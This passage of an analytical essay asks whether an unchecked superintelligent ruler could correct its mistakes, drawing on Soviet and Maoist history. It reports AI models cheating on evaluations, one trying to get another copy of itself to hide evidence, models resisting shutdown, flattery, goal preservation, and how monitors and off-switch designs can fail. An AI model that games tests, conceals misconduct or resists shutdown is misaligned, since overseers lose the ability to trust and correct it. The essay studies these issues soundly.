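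The Soviet leaders met the same day. The National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo, April 28, 1986* (1986) is a translation of the minutes. Gorbachev wanted to issue a statement quickly, and several colleagues agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been ambassador to Washington for 24 years, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the radioactive cloud anyway. Nobody in the minutes mentions Sweden, so the minutes don't show whether the Swedish alarm prompted that evening's announcement. But Dobrynin's remark shows that the leaders expected foreigners to find out.

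An earlier accident suggests that where the fallout landed mattered. In 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. The fallout came down inside the Soviet Union, and the government did not publicly admit the accident until 1989.

Even in 1986, the Soviet government disclosed only part of the truth about Chernobyl. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that about two weeks after the accident, the government raised the radiation dose it considered safe tenfold so that it would have fewer people to examine and treat. Foreign monitors who could measure the radioactive cloud over Stockholm had no way to check on patients in Kiev.

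### Repairing the other reactors

Soviet investigators identified the reactor's faults themselves. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) reports that Boris Shcherbina, who headed the official inquiry, told the Politburo on 3 July 1986 that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". The following month, Soviet experts gave the meeting in Vienna an account that mostly blamed the operators. The leaders could thus correct the reactors while still misleading outsiders about them.

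The World Nuclear Association's *RBMK Reactors* and the IAEA list the main changes:

| | Before the accident | After the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Normal reactivity margin (rods) | 26–30 | 43–48 |
| Effect of losing all cooling water | Up to +5β | About +1β |
| Time to insert the control rods | 18 seconds | 12 seconds |
| Extra fast-acting rods | None | 24 |
| Minimum power for steady operation | None | 700 megawatts |

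Engineers also redesigned the control rods so that no column of water remained beneath them. The fast-acting rods subtract at least 2β of reactivity in under 2.5 seconds, about twice what a total loss of water would now add. The IAEA took most of this from Soviet reports, but tests at the Ignalina and Leningrad plants in 1987 and 1988 confirmed how the new rods performed.

Foreign pressure later led to closures as well as repairs. Lithuania shut both Ignalina reactors, the second in 2009, as a condition of joining the European Union. Russia still runs seven RBMKs, according to NucNet, and expects to close the last of them by the mid-2030s.

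### Half a recovery for the Aral Sea

By the end of the 1980s the shrinking Aral Sea had split in two. After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the northern part belonged to Kazakhstan. In 2005, with a loan from the World Bank, Kazakhstan finished a dam that stopped the Syr Darya's water from draining south.

The northern sea now covers about 3,300 square kilometres. If it loses 0.85 metres a year to evaporation, as the old sea did, it needs only about 2.8 cubic kilometres of river water a year, a twentieth of what the whole sea once received. Farmers could therefore go on irrigating. The water rose by about two metres within a year and became less salty, and commercial fishing returned. Most of the southern sea has dried up.

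The break-up gave the northern shore a smaller government with more reason to care about it. But the break-up also divided the two rivers among several countries, some of which want to store water for winter electricity while others need it for summer crops. A single authority could settle such a dispute more easily, if it cared about everyone along the rivers.

### Which corrections need an outside world?

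Some of these corrections came from the ruler himself or people under his control, and others from people and events he could not control. The table shows which of these sources could still correct errors if one unchecked superintelligence ruled the world.

| What helped | Example | Under one unchecked world ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations by subordinates | Xinyang, the RBMK inquiry | Possible |
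| The ruler's own reversal | Mao on sparrows and on the Leap | Possible |
| Foreign detection | Forsmark | Absent |
| Foreign supplies | Canadian and Australian grain | Absent |
| Foreign comparison | Genetics in the West | Absent, except for past examples |
| Removal by rivals | Khrushchev in 1964 | Absent |
| The ruler's death | Mao in 1976 | Unlikely |
| Collapse of the state | The northern Aral Sea | Unlikely |

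If one unchecked superintelligence ruled everyone, there would by definition be no foreigners to help and no rivals who could remove it. Its death would be unlikely, because an AI system would not age and might protect its goals from change, but someone could in principle destroy or replace it.

A world ruler could still move grain from regions with good harvests to regions with bad ones, as Beijing did within China in 1954, but not if it had imposed the same bad farming method everywhere.

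Foreign rivalry also helped cause some of these errors, such as Mao's race to overtake Britain and the secrecy around the Soviet nuclear industry. A ruler without rivals would have less reason to hurry or keep such secrets. Considering only the loss of outside correction therefore overstates the extra danger of rule without rivals, though nobody can say by how much.

### Late corrections and impossible ones

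China could still feed the survivors of the famine once its government changed course, though it could not bring back the people who had starved. An error cannot be corrected when it has destroyed something the correction would need, such as a species that exists nowhere else or, in the extreme case, the people themselves.

How much outside correction matters depends on how soon the damage becomes permanent. If an error has a 10 per cent chance of being corrected each year, and half of that chance comes from outside, the chance falls to 5 per cent without outside correction.

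| Time until the damage is permanent | Never corrected in time, with outside help | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 59% | 77% |
| 30 years | 4% | 21% |

Many fast errors become permanent with or without outside help. For slow errors, losing that help makes permanent damage about five times as likely. Even with slow errors, correction can come too late. The Aral Sea declined over decades, and its southern part is probably gone for good.

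### Caplan's warning

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) argues that the outside world keeps totalitarian states from lasting. These states try to control nearly every part of their subjects' lives. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, Caplan observes that such regimes have ended through foreign defeat or after a change of leader.

Changes of leader are dangerous for these regimes because the next ruler may no longer believe in the system. Keeping future leaders away from foreign ideas could reduce that risk, but a country that shuts out foreign ideas falls behind its rivals, so it has to let some of its elite see how people live elsewhere. In an extract on Econlib (2005), Caplan concludes that the great political danger is movement towards world government, because a totalitarian world state would have no rivals to keep up with. He concludes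 that the great technological danger is anything that helps solve the problem of succession. He was writing about human rulers, but a ruler that never died would solve that problem completely.

In another extract, on Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand, though he admits that this involves guesswork. His estimate allows for the possibility that no world government ever forms, so the chance that one would turn totalitarian if it did form must be higher.

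North Korea is evidence against relying much on outside examples. Its ruling family has kept power through two successions with a far richer and freer South Korea next door. Lysenko's influence also lasted through decades of foreign progress in genetics. Rivals and outside examples make change more likely, but it can come too late to help a ruler's victims.

### Bostrom's case for a singleton

The strongest reason to accept the risks Caplan describes is that a divided world may destroy itself. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers the possibility that once technology reaches some level, civilisation will almost certainly be devastated by default. Cheap biological tools might let anyone with basic training kill millions of people. New weapons might give a decisive advantage to whichever country attacked first. Or a profitable activity might do terrible damage worldwide, with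 no single country having enough reason to stop it.

One careful government can't prevent any of these disasters if the others carry on. A singleton could, by enforcing the same rule everywhere. Bostrom adds that it could prevent a race to colonise space that would waste the resources there, and that a singleton created in advance might stop a small group from using a technological lead to dominate everyone else. But he accepts that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation, since "all the eggs are in one basket".

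Caplan and Bostrom can both be right about the dangers they describe, so the choice between a world government and a divided world depends on how large each danger is. Suppose, for illustration, that a world government has a 20 per cent chance of becoming permanently terrible within a thousand years but removes every other risk of permanent catastrophe, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. A divided world is then safer only if its own risk of such a catastrophe is below about 1 in 4,500 a year, and nobody knows whether it is.

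Bostrom's argument supports a much narrower kind of power than Mao had. A ruler can stop a war or a dangerous weapon without telling farmers how closely to plant their wheat. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligent singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as security, and be almost undetectable in daily life. Separate societies could then keep farming in different ways, selling each other grain and noticing each other's accidents. This would preserve many of the outside corrections for those societies' mistakes, but not for the singleton's. If the singleton was also unchecked, nobody could stop it from taking over the farms later.

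## Would a superintelligent ruler be misinformed?

If a superintelligence took over the farms, it would need to know how much they were growing, which doesn't take much intelligence to estimate. Even if the standard deviation of yields across fields were half the average, honest measurements of 400 randomly chosen fields would give the average yield to within about 5 per cent, 19 times out of 20. The Chinese government could have done this arithmetic in 1958, but it didn't have 400 measurements from people with no reason to lie.

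Greater intelligence would therefore help a ruler much less if its sources were no better than Mao's.

### Lying subordinates

Chinese officials misled Beijing because they had careers to protect and Beijing couldn't easily check their figures. A superintelligent ruler might use other AI systems as its officials, perhaps copies of itself. If they shared its aims, they would gain nothing by misleading it. If they had other aims, but the ruler could inspect their work or measure the harvest by satellite, it would catch most lies. So the Chinese precedent applies only if the officials have aims of their own and the ruler can't reliably check their work.

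Today's AI systems are a rough guide to such agents at best, but some already game the measures people use to judge them. In June 2026 METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test has more than 100 tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

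METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had tested in the same set-up. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In others, it slipped code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depends heavily on how METR counts these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
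|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

An evaluator who missed the cheating would have counted it as success and got a figure about 24 times as high as the one METR's usual method gives. Full grain trains misled leaders in Beijing in a similar way during the Great Leap Forward.

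METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied. It also thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol has a fixed tendency to deceive.

The model also sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide the evidence. METR was partly reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents. It also praised OpenAI for not training the model against its written reasoning, since a model penalised for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had only become better at avoiding detection.

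A ruler that inspects its agents has the same difficulty. If it punishes whatever the inspections find, it may end up with agents that are good at passing inspections, much as Mao's purges left him with officials who reported good harvests.

AI agents can still be inspected much more thoroughly than county secretaries could. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*. Automated checks screened every action before an agent carried it out. Of more than a billion decisions that month, they blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passes about 50 of them to people.

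No ministry has monitored its staff this closely. But the number of blocked actions doesn't show how many harmful ones got through. And because automated systems do nearly all of the checking, a ruler who relied on it would have to trust those systems instead of the officials.

### Judging its own performance

A ruler also needs to know how well its policies are working. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

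IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, describes how Anthropic estimated that Claude leads 26% of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude studied how the company had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. The estimate may well be right, but the rater could share the blind spots of the model it was rating, and rating more tasks would not remove them.

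Asking people is not clearly better. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a survey of how staff used the company's models was weak evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how its questions were framed. METR's previous research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Outsiders can help with both problems. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several other organisations access comparable to that of its employees. An unchecked ruler could appoint evaluators too, but it could also dismiss them, so their reports would not be external feedback.

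Even independent evaluators may have to accept limits on what they publish. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Advice that agrees with the ruler

A human dictator with AI advisers is a nearer prospect than a superintelligent ruler. The political scientists Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace warned in *Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 essay in Foreign Affairs, that such advisers could confirm a dictator's errors. The advisers would learn from data distorted by censorship and fear, but their conclusions would look objective.

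Suppose that in each of two districts, one house in ten hides grain. The ruler suspects district A, so inspectors search 900 houses there and only 100 in district B. They find 90 hidden stores in A and 10 in B. A program that learns from these counts will estimate that A has nine times as much hoarding, and will recommend sending more inspectors there.

A competent statistician would divide by the number of searches and see that the districts are alike. A superintelligence with the search records would hardly miss this. But it could not recover facts that nobody had recorded or that censors had destroyed. When four provinces each claimed a harvest of exactly 22.5 million tons, Beijing could have noticed that something was wrong. A superintelligence might notice too, but it still would not know the real harvests.

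Advisers may also flatter. Developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, and users often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback from users. This resembles Prendergast's explanation of yes-men, in which a boss rewards subordinates for matching his estimate. A superintelligent ruler could create the same problem by training its agents on its own approval. It could largely avoid the problem by rewarding them for predictions that proved correct, but only on questions that events eventually settle.

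### Fearful subjects

Satellites can measure a harvest, but they can't show whether villagers want to move to make room for a reservoir. The villagers may not be honest about this with a ruler they cannot resist.

Survey researchers have a partial solution. Suppose the ruler asks 1,000 villagers whether they oppose the move, and each tosses a coin in private. Those who get heads say "I oppose it" whatever they think, and those who get tails tell the truth. If 650 say they oppose it, about 500 of them got heads. The other 150 come from the 500 or so people who got tails, so roughly 30 per cent of the village objects, but nobody can tell which individuals they are.

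The method only works if the villagers believe that nobody saw the coin. A ruler with cameras everywhere, and the intelligence to guess people's opinions from their faces, would find that hard to promise. A secret ballot protected the members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences who voted against Lysenko's ally in 1964. Surveillance that improves a ruler's knowledge of harvests could make people less candid about their wishes, because it makes anonymity harder.

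A superintelligence might infer what people want from how they behave, and this would work where people have real choices. If half the families in a valley move away when the ruler lets them, their leaving is more reliable evidence of what they want than any survey. But if they can't leave, or think the ruler is watching for signs of disloyalty, their behaviour will be as guarded as their survey answers.

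The problem would also shrink if people had good reason to trust the ruler. A long record of never punishing honest answers would help, but it could not guarantee that the ruler would never start. In 1957 Mao invited criticism of the party, and within months he was purging people who had offered it. How far this precedent applies depends on whether people think they are in danger, so a ruler that meant no harm could still be misinformed if it could not prove its intentions.

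### Can one mind know enough?

Even honest and fearless subjects might be unable to tell a central ruler everything it needs to know. The economist Friedrich Hayek raised this objection to central planning during a long dispute about whether a socialist economy could work. In 1920 Ludwig von Mises argued that planners could not allocate resources efficiently, because machines and factories have no genuine prices unless people can own and trade them. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied in the 1930s that a planning board with enough information could set the prices itself.

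Hayek objected in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that no board could have that information. The facts an economy runs on are never "given" to a single mind. Much of the relevant knowledge concerns particular circumstances, such as which machine is idle or which ship has room for more cargo. It is scattered among millions of people and changes daily. Statistics can't convey it, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in quality and location, and those differences may determine what someone should do.

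Prices get around this. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users everywhere use less of it, though hardly any of them know why. Hayek accepted that a single mind with all the facts could conceivably reach the same result. His main objection was the difficulty of getting the facts to the planner, which a faster computer alone does not solve.

*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that advanced AI could solve both parts of the problem by turning local know-how into data that a headquarters can collect, and by processing far more of that data than a human manager can. The paper gives the example of the retailer Walmart, which began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987. Walmart's central managers, rather than its local ones, decided what each shop would stock.

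Their model has a headquarters and N local managers, each with one asset, such as a shop. Headquarters can keep track of K of the shops. Coordinating a shop with the others multiplies the value of its manager's extra effort by g, and a manager working alone would get a fraction a of the uncoordinated value. If all the managers are alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when

g > (N / K) × (1 + a(N + 1) / (N − 1))

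With 100 shops and a = 0.2, coordination has to make effort 12 times as valuable to justify central control if headquarters can follow only ten shops. If it can follow all 100, a factor of just over 1.2 is enough. AI raises K, the number of shops headquarters can follow, so it makes central control more attractive.

This shows that central control could become efficient, but it is weak evidence about an unchecked ruler. In the model, the managers and headquarters agree at the start on who will own what, and divide the proceeds according to what each contributes. Chinese villagers had no such bargaining power. Walmart also operates within a market, where its customers can shop elsewhere and its suppliers' prices give it information from outside the company.

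The economist Avi Goldfarb is wary of drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of the firm. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb adds that knowledge could instead flow from the center to individuals. Much of a restaurant chain's expertise is at headquarters, and AI could give it to the owner of a single restaurant. If AI spreads as widely as personal computers did, it may strengthen individuals more than central offices. Under a singleton, though, AI could spread that widely only if the singleton allowed it.

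Brynjolfsson and Hitzig themselves list limits to centralisation. Some skills are hard to put into words or data, AI systems have little data about rare situations, and unusual tastes are difficult to predict. Signals also take time to travel, although a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters in running a farm. They expect most of these limits to weaken as AI improves.

*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) is more sceptical. It calls total central control an illusion, because Soviet planners could not see enough of what was happening locally and in practice left many decisions to others. It also claims that fully describing one student's preferences over a semester's courses would take more storage than all the world's computers have.

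That seems too strong in the case of a student who picks five courses from 200. There are about 2.5 billion possible timetables, and a phone could store a score for each, but no student could supply the scores. People often work out what they want only when they face a choice, so some of the information a planner needs does not exist until someone has to choose.

Hayek's strongest point against a superintelligence may be that some knowledge can be used only with its owner's "active coöperation". A mechanic who resents the ruler can keep quiet about an idle machine. Better sensors would detect some of what he withholds, but not an improvement he thought of and didn't mention.

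A superintelligent ruler could also avoid much of the problem by leaving markets alone and reading the prices. A singleton need not set the price of tin, or close the grain markets as Mao's government did. Hayek's objection applies to a superintelligence to the extent that it replaces other people's decisions with its own.

### What nobody has tried

Some information doesn't exist because nobody has tried the policy or made the measurements that would produce it. When China set out to kill its sparrows, nobody had measured how many pests the birds ate or how fast the surviving insects would breed. A superintelligence would have lacked those measurements too. It might have learned more from the existing studies, but if two theories make the same predictions about everything anyone has observed and differ only about an untried policy, reasoning alone can't show which is right.

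Even good measurements have limited value in a chaotic system, where small errors grow exponentially. If errors grow at a rate λ, a forecast stays useful for a time

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerance / initial error)

Here the initial error is the error in the first measurement, and the tolerance is the largest error the forecaster can accept. Because of the logarithm, measuring a million times more precisely lengthens the forecast by only ln(1,000,000)/λ, or about 13.8/λ. If errors in a weather forecast double every two days, λ is about 0.35 per day, and the extra precision would extend the forecast by about 40 days. In the real atmosphere the smallest errors grow faster than the large ones, so the gain would be even smaller. A superintelligence setting grain quotas in October would not know whether the following summer would be dry.

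A superintelligent ruler could still plan for drought. Chaos prevents it from forecasting the weather on a particular day in the distant future, but not from estimating how often droughts happen. It could store grain for bad years, or wait to see the harvest before deciding how much to take, which would have saved many lives in 1959. Many important systems also aren't chaotic on the relevant timescale. Soviet planners, for example, correctly predicted that the Aral Sea would shrink.

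A careful ruler would also test a policy on a small scale before imposing it everywhere. Such trials are the best answer to missing data, and they would have exposed several of the errors in China and the Soviet Union. Side-by-side plots would have settled Lysenko's claims about vernalisation and close planting within a few seasons.

Small trials are less reliable when a policy's effect depends on its scale. If China had killed the sparrows in only five counties, birds from neighbouring counties would have flown in and eaten some of the insects, and the harm would have looked smaller than it was nationwide. A trial may also end too soon. The Virgin Lands produced a record harvest in their third year, and the worst dust storms came several years later. And nobody can fully test some changes, such as cooling the planet by putting particles into the upper atmosphere, without making them.

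Small trials are especially likely to miss rare disasters. Suppose a new farming method would ruin one county in a thousand. A trial in 30 counties would have a 97 per cent chance of showing no failures. The ruler would need to try the method in about 3,000 counties to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

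## Would a superintelligent ruler change course?

A trial can show a ruler that a policy is failing, but the ruler still has to withdraw it. Pride, fear of rivals and ideology can stop a human ruler from doing so, as they may have stopped Mao after Lushan. The officials who carried out the policy also have careers to protect.

An AI system need not have any of these motives. It could judge every policy by its future effects, without pride in its earlier decisions, and a singleton would have no rivals to exploit an admission of error. It might still refuse to back down for tactical reasons, for example if people obeyed it partly because they thought its orders were final. But refusing would then serve its aims, unlike a commitment failure, which works against them.

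Language models are trained to predict enormous amounts of human writing, and people often write to defend their own mistakes. A model might therefore learn to persist in its mistakes even without the pride that makes people do so.

### Escalation in language models

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, repeated Staw's investment experiment with o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. In 2,000 trials, the model divided $20 million between two divisions of a company. When the division that had received the first investment did badly, the model gave that division an average of $4.65 million if the model had made the first investment itself, and $5.18 million if a predecessor had. Staw's students gave about $13 million to failing divisions they had chosen themselves. In 500 trials as an adviser, the model never supported an executive who wanted to put more money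 into a failing division.

The model behaved very differently when Barkett and colleagues gave it a life story. In another 2,000 trials, it played a finance executive who had championed one division for over two decades. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college fees to pay. The division was declining and its rival was growing, but on average the model gave the declining division 69 per cent of a $50 million budget.

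This is weak evidence of escalation, because the study had no comparison group in which the executive lacked such a stake. A man with those stock options might also have a selfish reason to prop up the division, and the model may simply have played him convincingly. The study also reports that two copies of the model, deciding as equals, escalated in 99 per cent of trials, but its figures for that experiment contradict each other. Two groups of almost equal size gave one division 46 per cent and 99 per cent of the money, yet the reported overall average is 49 per cent.

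Models are also trained on text about the classic experiments. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, would go along with a group that gave an obviously wrong answer. It conformed 83 per cent of the time when the instructions named the Solomon Asch experiment that the task came from, and never otherwise. Past investment makes people about 35 percentage points more likely to continue, but the model showed no such sunk-cost effect, whether or not the instructions named it.

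In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) invented small collections of documents about fictional people and events to avoid famous scenarios. An AI agent had to search the documents to answer a question. Before it started, they inserted ten steps of fruitless searching into its record. In comparison runs, they gave it a record of the same length about unrelated documents. They checked whether the agent ever switched to a line of search that could lead to the answer.

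Eight of the nine models switched less often after a record of fruitless searching than after an unrelated record. For seven of them the drop was between 4 and 17 percentage points, while Qwen3-Next's rate fell from 87 per cent of trials to 23.5 per cent. Whether the researchers described the failed work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference. If the models had been justifying themselves, as Staw thought his students were, they should have persisted longer with their own work.

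A simpler explanation is that language models tend to continue patterns already in their text. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that six models became more likely to repeat a command after seeing it fail, and that telling them not to repeat it didn't help. Those models are tiny by current standards, but they show that a system can persist in a mistake even when it has no reputation to protect.

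Xiao and Yu also tested something closer to ideology by having a user suggest a wrong answer and ask the agent to check it. This made six of nine models less accurate, by 15 to 44 percentage points. Two of the six found evidence against the suggestion much less often. Three others opened such evidence almost as often as before but still gave more wrong answers. An instruction to look for opposing evidence raised one model's accuracy by 30 points and lowered another's by 10.

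Models may also stop exploring once something works. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) let 175 people and five models choose which of six potions to learn to brew in a game. People gradually tried more of the potions. Most of the models either kept brewing the first potion they had mastered or did surprisingly badly. A ruler that stopped exploring in this way could keep a tolerable policy and never find a better one.

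These experiments all used short, artificial tasks and existing models, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would be built like those models. The results also vary so much between models that persistence looks like a fault developers could find and reduce. A superintelligence would presumably recognise a sunk cost, so there is little reason to expect it to keep a policy that no longer serves its aims, though it might still cling to the aims themselves.

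### Why a ruler might protect its aims

Suppose a superintelligent ruler's only aim is to grow as much grain as possible. Its subjects ask it to care about their rest as well. It expects to harvest 500 million tons a year with its present aim and 450 million with the new one. Since it judges every option by tons of grain, it will reject the change, even if it understands that people would be happier.

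Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, and later Bostrom argued that an agent with almost any fixed goal has a reason to prevent anyone from changing that goal, because it is more likely to achieve the goal if its future self still wants to. It also has a reason to stay switched on and to gain resources. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

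Such a ruler would act on complaints about its methods but not about its objective. If a farmer showed it that close planting lowers yields, it would stop close planting at once to get more grain. If he said that grain was not worth eighty hours of work a week, the ruler would have no use for the information, because he would be describing a fault in the objective itself.

One exception is that an agent may accept new goals when others would punish it for keeping the old ones. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of criminal systems that agree to adopt law-abiding goals to avoid imprisonment. This exception wouldn't help the subjects of an unchecked singleton, because nobody could imprison it.

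*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) challenges the argument itself, pointing out that an agent may have many goals at once and that some, such as respect for human preferences, could conflict with preserving itself. Such goals could also conflict with keeping its goals unchanged. A ruler that wanted grain but also wanted people to be able to change its mind might accept the request for rest. This is a good reply to the claim that every capable agent would resist change, but it relies on someone having given the ruler the right second goal.

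The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what an agent would do if its desires were picked at random. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), he found that it would be biased towards keeping those desires and towards choices that leave more options open later, but that neither was guaranteed. Even a bias may be worrying in an agent that rules the world, though it doesn't show that such an agent would normally resist change.

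The experimental evidence is about shutdown rather than changes to a model's goals. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. The three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate dropped to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Another team found that explaining how to comply, or why, ended the resistance in the three models it tested. Much of this behaviour looks like confusion about which instruction mattered more. That is reassuring about those models, which date from 2025, but they only had maths problems to finish, so the results are little evidence of how a superintelligence would act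 if complying meant losing its rule over the world.

### Goodhart's law

People who build a superintelligent ruler might aim it at a sensible measure of something they care about, and the ruler might then pursue the measure instead of the thing itself. Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a government judges schools by the percentage of children who can read a set passage aloud. Each million yuan it spends on teaching children to read raises the pass rate by half a percentage point, so 40 million yuan teaches another 20% of the children to read. A cleverer government notices that children can pass by memorising the passage, and that paying for this raises the pass rate by two points per million. It spends its 40 million yuan on memorisation, and the pass rate rises by 80 points without any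 children learning to read.

The second government achieved its own aim better because it was more intelligent. It would also know that the children couldn't read, so a teacher's honest report would change nothing. If the government cared about the pass rate only as evidence of something else, the report would matter a great deal.

### The off-switch game

That suggests building a ruler that treats its stated aim as a clue to what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple version. A robot wants to do whatever is best for a person, but isn't sure what that is. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which lets the person switch it off.

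Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If the robot waits, and the person blocks the action only when it is bad, the result is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot therefore gains 4 by deferring. It defers because the person's decision gives it useful information, not because it values obedience for its own sake.

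The gain depends on the robot's doubt. If it is certain that the action is good, acting and deferring are both worth 10. And if the person sometimes makes the wrong decision, a confident robot loses by asking:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act immediately | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to a person who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
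| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With these payoffs, deferring is better than acting only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off. A superintelligence might come to see all of us as toddlers. It might be right about most questions of fact, but people usually know more than a ruler does about what they want.

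A robot made to doubt itself too much will be of little use. The model also assumes that the robot can learn about its aim only from the person's decision. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch first, study the question, and then decide for itself.

### When the doubt is in the wrong place

The argument fails if the robot starts with the wrong beliefs about what people might want. In the example above, a robot that is wrongly certain the action is good acts immediately and gets 2 on average, when it would have averaged 5 by deferring even to the fallible person.

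Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming mistake could make a system ignore an order to stop. In the example, an action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In one system out of ten, a programmer has put a plus where there should be a minus, so the system calculates that the action is worth either 2 or 54. The system is still uncertain, as the off-switch model recommends, but it ignores the order because both possible values are positive. The harmful action is therefore taken in 5 per cent of all cases, which produces an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. This is more than the largest possible gain, which is 2.

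Evidence can't correct a superintelligent ruler's mistaken belief if the ruler gives the truth zero probability. If it starts out certain that people don't care about rest, it will find another explanation for every complaint about overwork, as Mao did for low grain deliveries.

Carey found that the game became worth playing again if the designers forced the system to obey the shutdown order. But a faulty system would avoid the situation in which people might give the order, if it could. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) instead adds separate safety goals, including one for keeping the off switch working, and offers a proof that they guarantee deference in a version of the game. The proof applies to the real world only as far as the game resembles it, but it suggests that designers could make deference a goal in its own right.

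Even a ruler that deferred to its subjects would be unchecked if it could stop deferring whenever it liked. They would be relying on it to stay uncertain about the right things.

### Would it prefer reversible actions?

An optimist might say that a superintelligence would know about the errors of Mao and Khrushchev, realise that it might be wrong too, and avoid doing anything it could not undo.

Suppose the ruler is considering draining a wetland to grow rice. It is 90 per cent sure that draining would produce a gain of 100. If it is wrong, draining would permanently destroy a fishery, at a loss of 200. Draining now is therefore worth 70 on average (0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200). A small reversible trial would settle the question at a loss of 5, so starting with the trial is worth 85 on average (0.9 × 100 − 5). The optimist is right that a sensible ruler would run the trial.

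But if the ruler were 99 per cent sure, draining the wetland now would be worth 97 and the trial only 94. Caution protects people against the mistakes a ruler suspects it might be making. An overconfident ruler will underestimate how much caution it needs.

The ruler's aims matter too. If it doesn't care about the people who live off the fishery, it counts their loss as zero. Draining the wetland is then worth 90, even at 90 per cent confidence, and the trial would waste 5. The Aral Sea planners made roughly this calculation.

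Gallow's result gives the optimist some support, since it suggests that many agents would lean towards keeping options open. But *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that nobody has shown how strong this preference would be. The options would also be the ruler's own, and it could keep more of them by taking away other people's, starting with their option to replace it.

### How an institution could fix an error in place

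Human rulers have rarely managed to lock in their aims for long. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) list foreign intervention, ageing and death, and technological or social change among the past causes of instability. A singleton that didn't age would not face the first two. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can, would make much more durable institutions possible. They write in their online summary, also titled *AGI and lock-in*, that such institutions could pursue almost any set of values for at least millions of years.

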